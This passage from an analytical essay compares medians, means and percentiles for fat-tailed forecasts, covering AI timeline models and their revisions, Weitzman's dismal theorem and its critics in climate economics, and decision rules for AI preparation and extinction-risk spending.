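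The two sides were closer than their rhetoric suggested. Both recommended modelling the whole distribution instead of concentrating on point estimates, but they disagreed more about what to do with the extremes. Ioannidis and his co-authors argued that if governments consider the worst cases for a disease, they should also consider the worst cases for lockdowns, including the harm to health and the economy. That seems right as far as it goes, and neither the mean nor the median death toll would settle that disagreement.

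### When the model changes

The median leaves out information about the tail. It is stable when only the tail assumptions change, but it shifts when a modeller changes the structure of the forecast.

The AI Futures Model originally extrapolated AI's time horizon, which is the length of coding tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI can complete at a given success rate. One parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before. In his note for METR, Kwa reports that changing this parameter could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value.

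A simplified version shows why this parameter is so powerful. Suppose the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later doubling takes d times as long as the previous one. The time needed for n doublings is

T = t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

or just n × t₁ when d = 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes five months and that full automation needs twelve, which would raise a time horizon of an hour to about two working years.

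| d | Time to twelve doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 years |
| 0.9 | 3.0 years |
| 1 | 5.0 years |
| 1.1 | 8.9 years |
| 1.2 | 16.5 years |

These are central estimates and involve no assumptions about the tail. A forecaster could know exactly the current horizon, the current pace and the target, and still be unsure whether the wait is two years or sixteen. The 69-year gap between the two wordings in the survey of AI researchers was also between medians.

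Critics found a related problem in the model that the group published in April 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027*. That model gave a weight of about 40–45% to growth in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, and d is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into t₁/(1 − d) months, where t₁ is the length of the first doubling in months. Here d was 0.9 and t₁ was 4.5, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months regardless of where it started. The model also assumed that AI would speed up research along the way, which brought the date closer still.

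One critic cut the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. At a constant pace, the extra 36 doublings would have taken more than thirteen years, but the most likely date remained around 2026 and the median moved only to 2035. Progress accelerated in almost half of the runs, and nearly all of those finished early, so they largely determined the early percentiles. Only a few of the other runs had to finish early for the median to be early too.

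Lifland replied that 2027 and 2035 were very different medians, but later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. In a fuller response, the group argued that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If acceleration depends on how capable AI is, a much less capable AI should also start with slower doublings, which moves the whole curve to the right. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't show that the acceleration is real. For that, the group relied mainly on two conceptual arguments. One is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling could never reach. The other is that the skills needed for very long tasks, such as planning and correcting mistakes, carry over from one task to another better than specialised knowledge does.

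A critic drew six other curves that he considered arguably consistent with the same historical data. Five reached the forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder at dates between 2026 and 2035, and the sixth never did. The forecasters said they agreed with this part of the critique. They still thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone, while the critic thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support.

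Fixing the ordinary mistakes that critics had identified, along with a few smaller ones, also moved one forecaster's median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. One error in how the code interpolated AI's contribution to research accounted for nine months of the delay.

### A year of revisions

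The forecasters have changed their medians often. According to the AI Futures Project's history, Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. By November 2025 it had moved later, to 2035. Kokotajlo's went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in late 2022, before returning to 2030.

The Automated Coder medians moved quickly in 2026:

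| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the AI Futures Project explained that coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, based largely on measurements. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based on his favorable impression of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At a steady four months per doubling, agents would reach the lower threshold about six months sooner.

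By August the group had found ways to rely less on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple model based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching that target takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A target of 32, as in the full model, would add less than four months. The current uplift matters more, since a value of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, would make the wait 44 months.

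The full model could set the ability needed for an Automated Coder by time horizon, uplift or AI companies' revenue. All three gave quite similar dates, which surprised the forecasters. This agreement is better evidence for a median than more Monte Carlo runs would be, although the three versions share the rest of the model and could all be wrong for the same reason. Kwa's much simpler model also gave him the impression that the original model's conclusions were fairly robust.

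Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, an acceleration that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters then moved their medians for a superhuman AI researcher into 2027. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, the median was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

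Much of this movement is to the forecasters' credit, since a median should respond to new evidence, but it was large. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder had been 2032, and eleven months later he expected an even more capable AI in 2027. An observation from the outer 4% of one of the model's predictions caused much of the final shift. A median is insensitive to how far a forecast's tail extends, but it can still move a long way when something very unlikely under the forecast happens.

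### Two clusters, or a high chance of never

How much a median moves depends on how densely the probability is packed around it. If we transfer a small probability ε from well before the median to well after it, the median moves later by about

ε / f(m)

where f(m) is the probability density at the median. If little probability lies nearby, the density is low and the median moves a long way.

In the August forecasts for the Automated Coder, moving five percentage points of probability from before the median to beyond the 90th percentile would make the old 55th percentile the new median. With log-linear interpolation, this would delay Kokotajlo's median by about two months and Lifland's by about fifteen months. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile is April 2030, and Lifland's is October 2070.

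The effect is strongest when the probability lies in two clusters. Suppose a forecaster thinks current methods will either lead to AGI in one to three years or fail, in which case AGI will take 20 to 40 years. Suppose also that every date within a cluster is equally likely.

| Chance that current methods succeed | Median wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2.9 years | 15.4 years |
| 48% | 20.8 years | 16.6 years |

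A change of four percentage points moves the median by almost 18 years and the mean by little more than one, and no forecaster can justify choosing 52% over 48%. The mean is steadier here, but it falls in the gap of years when the forecaster thinks AGI cannot arrive, so neither number is a good headline. Cont and colleagues prove that percentiles are robust, but their proof excludes a limiting case of this problem, in which exactly half the probability lies on each side of the gap and any value in the gap is a median.

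A high chance of never causes a similar jump, with the second cluster at infinity. If p is the probability of never, the overall median is the conditional forecast's quantile at

0.5 / (1 − p)

where the conditional forecast covers only the cases in which the event happens. Suppose that forecast is exponential with a mean of ten years.

| Probability of never | Quantile of the conditional forecast | Overall median |
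|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 6.9 years |
| 20% | 0.625 | 9.8 years |
| 40% | 0.833 | 17.9 years |
| 45% | 0.909 | 24 years |
| 49% | 0.980 | 39 years |
| 49.9% | 0.998 | 62 years |
| 50% | 1 | infinite |

As the probability of never approaches one half, the median moves into the tail of the conditional forecast, and the choice of tail family matters again. The lognormal and log-logistic curves fitted earlier to Lifland's December forecast both had a median wait of 6.5 years. If we treat them as conditional forecasts and add a 49% chance of never, their medians rise to about 226 and 330 years.

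## What did climate economists conclude when expected losses hinged on the tail?

Economists who study climate change couldn't switch to the median when the tail became a problem, because cost–benefit analysis compares a policy's cost with its expected benefit, which is a mean. They have argued about what to do instead since the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He showed that, under fairly general assumptions, the expected benefit of protecting people from a future catastrophe has no upper limit.

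### How the expected value becomes infinite

The theorem starts from the idea that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Economists often express this with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

marginal utility = C^(−η)

Here C is consumption, marginal utility is the value of one extra unit of consumption, and η measures risk aversion. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value for η. If η is 2, someone whose consumption halves values an extra unit four times as much.

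His model has only two dates, today and about two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, and C is what people will have in the future after climate damage. Weitzman asks how much we would give up today to guarantee people one more unit then. The answer is the expected value of C^(−η), multiplied by a discount factor for the delay. He derives it roughly as follows:

1. Let Y be the logarithm of C. Marginal utility is then e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls.
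2. Suppose Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Expected marginal utility is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite but rises very steeply with s. With η = 2 and μ = 0, it is 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and 66 million when s is 3.
3. Now suppose nobody knows s. We have n observations, which Weitzman interprets as the findings of n studies, and a prior belief that gives each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k). Averaging over every value of s that remains possible turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. It looks similar in the middle, but its tails follow a power law.
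4. As Y falls, marginal utility rises exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power of Y. Their product eventually grows without limit, so expected marginal utility is infinite.

More data make the tail thinner, but never thin enough to offset the rise in marginal utility. Suppose the evidence is so extensive that the chance of Y falling below −x shrinks as x^(−10). A fall to 0.1% of today's consumption is then 58 times less likely than a fall to 1%. The next tenfold fall is 18 times less likely again, and the one after that 9 times. But each tenfold fall makes marginal utility 100 times larger, so the worse outcomes always contribute more to its expected value.

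Weitzman credits the economist John Geweke with the first version of this example, in 2001. Weitzman's own theorem doesn't need a bell curve, and it holds even if Y has a hard lower limit, as long as nobody knows how far away that limit is. A prior that falls faster than any power of s would give a finite answer, but Weitzman points out that the answer would then depend critically on the details of that prior. Unlike the impossibility results for means, his theorem allows a prior belief, but most of the priors he considers still don't give a finite answer.

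### Putting a floor under consumption

To get a finite number, Weitzman assumes that consumption can't fall below some disastrous level D. He ties D to the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people pay to reduce a small risk of death. Let V be that value as a multiple of annual consumption. Then

D = (1 + (η − 1)V)^(−1/(η−1))

Studies of individuals put V at very roughly 100, which gives a D of about 1% of today's consumption when η is 2. Weitzman thinks the appropriate V is presumably much higher for a climate catastrophe, because it might end civilisation. With the same η, a V of 1,000 gives a D of about 0.1%.

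The final version of the dismal theorem is about this bound. With any fixed amount of data, expected marginal utility grows without limit as V increases. Enough data would eventually bring expected marginal utility to its true value for any fixed V, but the amount needed depends on V.

Weitzman gives one example of what this means for policy. If V is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid it. With η = 2, his equations give the share they would pay to remove a probability q as

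qV / (1 + qV)

| V | Floor on consumption | Share paid to avoid a 0.5% risk | Share paid to avoid a 0.05% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 83% |

Weitzman thought V could be known to within a factor of ten at best. The floor makes the answer finite but hardly more certain, because an error of that size in either V or the probability is enough to change it from a third of all consumption to more than four fifths.

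### Nordhaus on when the theorem applies

William Nordhaus, who built DICE, one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) argued that the theorem's conditions don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010) identified two of these conditions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. Marginal utility must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of such low consumption must shrink too slowly to offset that rise.

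Nordhaus challenged the first condition with an example about an asteroid. Suppose there is a tiny chance that one will destroy humanity, and we could deflect it for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay even if the chance is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nobody behaves like this, and he proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

For the second condition he used a simpler model in which 1/C has a Pareto tail. In terms of the tail index α, expected marginal utility is infinite only when

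η ≥ α

A fat tail alone therefore doesn't make the expectation infinite, because with α = 4 and η = 2 it is finite. In Weitzman's version it is infinite even with these values, because he gives the power-law tail to the logarithm of consumption, which makes very low consumption far more likely than any Pareto tail for 1/C would.

Nordhaus then estimated the tail from economic history, using the change in output per person over every ten-year period in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of these periods and by more than half in 1.1%. For declines above 15%, he estimated α at about 4.2. He concluded that only someone with a risk aversion of around 4 or more would face an infinite expected value, which seemed higher than people normally show.

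This evidence is weaker than it looks. For declines of more than 70%, his estimate of α was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. By his own rule, a risk aversion of 2.4 would then be enough, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that economists commonly use. Also, when one country collapses, others can still trade with it and send aid, so national collapses may be a poor guide to a global one.

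Nordhaus also argued that the theorem doesn't include policy. It describes how bad the future might be, whereas cost–benefit analysis measures how much a particular action would change the future. The tail therefore matters to a decision only to the extent that the decision changes it. For example, if asteroids could cause unlimited losses but we could do nothing to stop the worst ones, those losses wouldn't affect how much we should spend.

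### Pindyck on thin tails

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, accepted that the distribution of future warming might well be fat-tailed but denied that this settles how much to spend. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares an exponential distribution of warming with a Pareto distribution, each chosen to give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C by the end of the century.

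| Warming of at least | Exponential | Pareto, α = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 36% | 23% |
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

In his model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, so when η = 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)². Expected marginal utility is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the Pareto.

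Pindyck then assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. He argues that even if zero consumption means death, the value of avoiding death is very large but finite. His formulas give the following expected marginal utilities, which determine how much a policy to limit warming is worth.

| Marginal utility stops rising at | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
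| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 30°C | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| Never | 13 | infinite |

If the limit is below about 10°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending. It gives a higher chance of moderate warming, and once marginal utility has stopped rising, 20°C counts for no more than 10°C. If marginal utility triples at the limit, to reflect the loss of future generations, the thin-tailed distribution still justifies more spending for limits up to about 6°C.

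Pindyck also raised the mean of the exponential distribution from 2°C to 3°C to match the Pareto's. The thin-tailed exponential then justifies more spending than the Pareto for any limit up to about 26°C. But this comparison favours the thin tail, because raising the mean increases the exponential's chance of more than 4.5°C from about 10% to 22%.

Pindyck's conclusion that the choice between fat and thin tails is not decisive by itself seems right. But the table also supports Weitzman, because raising the limit from 10°C to 100°C makes the fat-tailed result five times as large and leaves the thin-tailed one almost unchanged. Pindyck knew of no data that could distinguish between the two distributions, and nobody has observed what an extra unit of consumption is worth in a world 30°C warmer.

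### Does a limit on warming help?

A physical limit on temperature would be less arbitrary than a limit on marginal utility. Nordhaus cites *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics* (2010), by Christopher Costello, Michael Neubert, Stephen Polasky and Andrew Solow, as rigorously showing that a finite upper limit on the uncertain climate parameter prevents the infinite result.

Nordhaus also suggested cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at around 12°C. He drew on an Antarctic ice core that records both temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. A simple comparison of the two gives about 10.8°C per doubling. Nordhaus treated this as an upper limit because warming itself releases carbon dioxide, so the comparison overstates how much warming carbon dioxide causes.

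Weitzman's own estimates were much higher. He assumed a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He wrote that these figures were "most definitely not based on hard science". He had averaged the 95th percentiles of climate sensitivity from 22 published studies, which gave 7°C, and then allowed for the additional greenhouse gases that warming would release from frozen soils and other natural stores.

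Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles from 22 studies, one of which was infinite. He replaced that one with 8.2°C, a figure from a summary that had removed all probability above 10°C. Using 30°C instead would have raised the average by a degree, and keeping the original figure would have made it infinite. Nordhaus objected to averaging percentiles, arguing that studies that are at least partly independent should first be combined into one distribution and the percentiles taken from that.

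But a limit on climate sensitivity doesn't determine the size of the loss. If greenhouse gases tripled, a sensitivity of 12°C would still mean about 19°C of warming, and economists have little idea how much damage that would do. According to Pindyck, DICE projects a 19% loss of consumption at 10°C, while his own formula gives 91%. With η = 2, marginal utility is then 1.5 under DICE and 121 under Pindyck's formula.

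Weitzman had made this argument before Nordhaus proposed the limit. Most models, he wrote, multiply consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where a is set to match estimated losses at 2°C or 3°C. He thought e^(−aT²) was more reasonable at high temperatures, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. If both formulas give a 2% loss at 2.5°C, the remaining consumption is as follows.

| Warming | 1/(1 + aT²) | e^(−aT²) |
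|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 92% | 92% |
| 10°C | 75% | 72% |
| 20°C | 43% | 27% |
| 30°C | 25% | 5% |

Evidence from mild warming can't distinguish between the two formulas. With η = 2, marginal utility at 30°C is about 16 with the first and 340 with the second. Below 12°C they differ so little that the choice between them would be unimportant if warming had a firm limit of 12°C. The choice between DICE and Pindyck's formula would still matter a great deal.

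### What happened in the larger models

Integrated assessment models combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy, and researchers often run them as Monte Carlo simulations. Weitzman warned that these simulations usually miss the far tail or cut it off. He wanted them to include even losses of 99% of consumption or more, and to sample the worst cases far more often than their probability suggests.

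Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010) found that the integrated assessment model DICE gives optimistic results under its default settings but projects economic disasters when key uncertain parameters take other plausible values. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic costs into another such model, and the model's welfare estimates depended strongly on the tail. The weight given to future people's welfare could still matter under plausible assumptions, although Weitzman had suggested that the debate about discounting might be secondary.

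Discounting can still matter, partly because of timing. *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe*, a post about a paper on the physics of the tail, emphasises that the ocean warms very slowly and that high climate sensitivity takes a long time to have its full effect. The worst outcomes would therefore arrive late, when a discounted loss counts for less. Weitzman acknowledged this, but if losses have no upper limit, no fixed discount factor above zero can make their expected value finite.

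Assuming thin tails can lead to very different policy advice. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck fitted gamma distributions, which have thin tails, to published estimates of warming and its economic impact. Society's willingness to pay to limit warming was generally below 2% of consumption, compared with 83% in Weitzman's example. Pindyck got higher values only when he assumed extreme parameter values or a substantial shift in the distribution of temperature. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but most of the gap comes from how each economist treated outcomes that nobody has observed.

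### Is fragility a result?

Weitzman never claimed that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change, and he agreed that economists can easily remove the infinity by limiting utility, cutting off the distribution or choosing another prior. But he argued that the problem remains, because the result is then a large number that depends on a limit nobody understands. He thought the only legitimate solution was prior knowledge that actually restricts the total damage, as when a risk affects only one small part of someone's wealth.

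On this view, the instability of an answer is information about the problem, and an analyst who gets a stable answer by leaving out the tail hides that information. Weitzman therefore wanted anyone who ignored the tail to explain why it didn't matter. He thought economists might help most by admitting that their cost–benefit estimates could be arbitrarily inaccurate, depending on what they assumed about extreme damage and where they cut off the distribution. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to their particular form.

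The argument is a reason to have less confidence in estimates that omit the tail, but it doesn't establish how much to spend. A calculation that gives 33% or 83% depending on a guess about V gives little support to either figure. Weitzman recognised this. He wanted economists to keep using cost–benefit analysis, but not to treat V as just another number to look up. He advised them to study the worst cases more and to look for ways of making them less likely at an acceptable cost. He also asked how the bad tail of climate change compares with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

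Pindyck added that climate change competes with other possible catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism or an uncontrollable virus. If we would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each of twelve such catastrophes considered alone, the total would be 120% of GDP, so we would have to pay less for each, no matter how fat its tail was.

The three economists agreed on the mathematics. The expected value is infinite if marginal utility has no upper limit and the probability of very low consumption shrinks too slowly to compensate. Limiting either one enough makes it finite. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), Antony Millner examined the main criticisms and judged that extending the model could answer objections to fat tails or to the theorem's relevance for policy. He found the objection to unlimited marginal utility stronger, but it left open how a society should value a catastrophe.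 That question is partly ethical, so better climate data wouldn't answer it.

Climate economists did not agree on whether the tail should drive policy. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there is "no universal rule" for when to apply cost–benefit analysis. Weitzman also wanted to decide case by case, according to how much we know from data and from prior reasoning. We know the orbits of large asteroids and have a record of their past impacts, and the long history of natural selection suggests that the artificial genes in genetically modified crops would be unlikely to compete. He thought we had much less of either kind of knowledge about rapid warming, so he took its tail more seriously. His list of comparable dangers also included "runaway computer systems", and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement", but neither tried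 to estimate how fat those tails might be.

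## Which tail matters for decisions about AI?

Nordhaus's point that a tail matters to a decision only to the extent that the decision changes it holds for AI too. Nobody has to choose a mean arrival date. People choose when to have a law ready, how much to spend on safety research or whether to take a two-year degree. The usual rule is to pick the action with the lowest expected loss:

choose a to minimise E[loss(a, X)]

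Here a is the action, X is the uncertain quantity, such as an arrival date, and E is the average over the whole forecast. The choice depends only on how the actions' outcomes differ. If two actions work out equally well whenever AI arrives after 2085, the part of the forecast after 2085 cancels when we compare them, however much it adds to the mean date.

### When to be ready

Suppose a government wants emergency procedures for the Automated Coder in place by some date d. If the Automated Coder arrives before d, the government suffers a loss of L for each year it is unprepared. If the Automated Coder arrives after d, the government hurried more than it needed to and suffers a loss of c for each year it was ready early.

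Now postpone d by one day. In the futures where the Automated Coder has already arrived by d, the government is unready for one more day, at a cost of L/365. In all the others it saves a day of haste, worth c/365. If F(d) is the probability of arrival by d, postponing pays as long as L × F(d) is smaller than c × (1 − F(d)). The best date is where the two are equal:

F(d) = c / (c + L)

This is a percentile of the forecast. If a year of unreadiness is nine times as bad as a year of haste (L = 9c), it is the 10th percentile. Retailers use the same formula to decide how much stock to order. Again only as an example, the table applies the formula to Lifland's December 2025 percentiles, with log-linear interpolation between them.

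| Cost of a year's unreadiness, compared with a year's haste | Percentile to plan for | Best date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10th | 2027.5 |
| 3 times | 25th | 2028.6 |
| The same | 50th | 2032.5 |
| One third | 75th | 2051.8 |
| One ninth | 90th | 2085 |

With L = 9c, the best date is 2027.5 whatever the late tail looks like. If the mean wait is infinite, the expected cost of haste is infinite for every date d, but the expected difference in cost between any two dates is finite, so we can still compare them.

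With L = 9c, planning for the median date instead of the 10th percentile adds about 12c to the expected loss, equivalent to twelve extra years of haste. Planning for 2048.8, the mean date under a Pareto tail with α = 2, adds about 100c.

The late tail affects the best date to act only if acting too early does more than nine times as much harm as acting too late. This might be true for a university deciding when to close a course that AI will make obsolete, because closing it decades too early could do far more harm than running it a few years too long.

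The 10th percentile is also a tail estimate, and a forecaster can't check it much better than the 90th. But AI can't arrive before today, so the early tail has a firm limit close by. In this example, no change to the earliest tenth of the forecast could have moved the best date forward by more than eighteen months. Assuming constant yearly costs is a more serious weakness. If being unprepared for even a day after AI arrives would be a disaster, we need a different formula, although the early part of the forecast would still matter a great deal.

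### What an arrival is worth

Someone may also want to know what the arrival of advanced AI is worth today. Suppose it brings a one-time benefit of one unit, and we discount the future at 5% a year. If AI arrives after T years, that benefit is worth e^(−0.05T) today.

The last 10% of Lifland's forecast starts 59 years after the beginning of 2026, when a unit is worth only 0.052. It therefore adds at most 0.1 × 0.052, or about 0.005, to the expected value, and it adds nothing if the Automated Coder never arrives in those cases. The first 90% adds about 0.586. So the expected value is between 0.586 and 0.591 whatever the tail is, while the mean date can be anywhere from about 2043 to infinity.

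A lower discount rate gives the tail more influence. The last tenth could add at most 0.041 at a 1.5% rate and at most 0.1 with no discounting. It can't add more than 0.1 because the benefit is never worth more than one unit.

The mean wait is the right number for valuing a different asset, one that pays one unit every year until AI arrives. Without discounting, the expected total payout equals the mean wait in years, so it could be anything from 16.9 units to infinity. At a 5% discount rate, the expected present value is between 8.2 and 8.3 units.

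### Losses and growth

For losses, the upper tail matters because it represents damage that people would bear. Suppose the damage from an AI disaster has a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 billion, and a safety measure would reduce the damage by 10%, whatever its size. The measure is worth an average of $300 million per disaster if the tail exponent α is 1.5, and $1.1 billion if α is 1.1. If it instead prevented only the first $1 billion of damage, it would be worth $1 billion in both cases.

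Growth has an upper tail too, since some models of AI end in infinite output. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction that prospect would justify. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, added a constant, ū, to the utility function that Weitzman used:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here γ is risk aversion, which Weitzman called η. When γ is 1, the second term becomes log c. Jones gives death a utility of zero and sets ū so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. That matches American figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption.

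In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Continuing to use AI is worthwhile until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which here is 10.

| Risk aversion γ | Years of use | Final consumption, relative to today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
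| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the best choice in all three rows is not to use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration.

The first two rows differ so much because utility rises without limit as consumption grows when γ = 1, but has an upper bound when γ = 2. That bound is ū, which is 7, and people today are already at 6. We can use Jones's functions to calculate what one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking for a permanent jump in consumption, assuming no other growth.

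| Consumption multiplied by | Risk worth taking, γ = 1 | Risk worth taking, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14% |
| 1 million | 70% | 14% |
| Infinity | 100% | 14% |

With γ = 1, capping the gain at a thousandfold gives a very different answer from capping it at a millionfold. Without a cap, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, which Jones finds unappealing. With γ = 2, raising the cap above about tenfold hardly changes the answer.

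His fuller model allows for consumption growth of 2% a year without AI, which makes the gamble less attractive. At γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI brings 10% growth and 7.1% if it brings infinite consumption immediately, so whether growth explodes matters little to anyone who accepts that utility function.

But longer lives can make the tail matter again. If AI also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because in Jones's model they are in the same units as the risk of death. When he also gives more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk in the version with infinite consumption rises to 91%. His equations divide the value of the future by an effective discount rate, which here is only 0.05% a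 year with AI and 0.55% without it. As the rate with AI approaches zero, the value of succeeding grows without limit. This is the same problem as dividing a distance by a growth rate that might be near zero.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from longer lives. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, rather than never, increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below

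1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it rose to 14,000 years, the break-even risk would be 99.7%, so past a certain point further gains in life expectancy barely change it. Bostrom also tries a utility function in which later years count for somewhat less than earlier ones. In the simple choice above, his preferred curvature would lower the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%.

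These percentages compare only two options, and he then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. With that option, the best plan for many parameter settings is to develop the capability quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it. The length of that pause depends more on how fast safety research progresses than on whether people would live for 1,400 years or 14,000.

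### When only the probability is left

If the worst outcome has a fixed value V and probability p, it contributes p × V to expected loss. This contribution depends only on p and requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, the danger comes after ten years, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. He gives no value to future generations.

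| Risk of extinction without any spending | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0% |

With the other inputs unchanged, spending falls to zero at a risk of about 0.24%. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, well above every risk in the table.

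Jones also ran ten million simulations with uncertain inputs. When the risk was equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 2%, the average of the best spending shares was 8.1%, and the best share was zero in a third of the runs. When he raised the top of the range to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. The mean again depends heavily on an upper bound that no data can settle, this time on a probability. A government can't tell which of the simulated worlds it is in, so it needs the single share that does best on average across all of them, which may differ from the average of the best shares.

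Verifying p may be no easier than verifying the shape of a tail. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the odds in favour of a 0.1% risk over a 1% risk rise by less than 1% (a factor of 0.999/0.99). If the catastrophe does happen, nobody would be left to learn from it. But an error in p has a more limited effect. A tenfold error in p changes p × V tenfold, whereas a small error in α can change the mean from finite to infinite.

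### Which years to plan for

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues against planning for any single date. His median date for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He wants governments to do much more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are neglecting projects that take a long time to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

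His example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The calculation is

expected value = value if in time × P(T > 5 years)

and it uses a single point on the exceedance curve. Neither Ord's median nor the hundred-year end of his range affects it.

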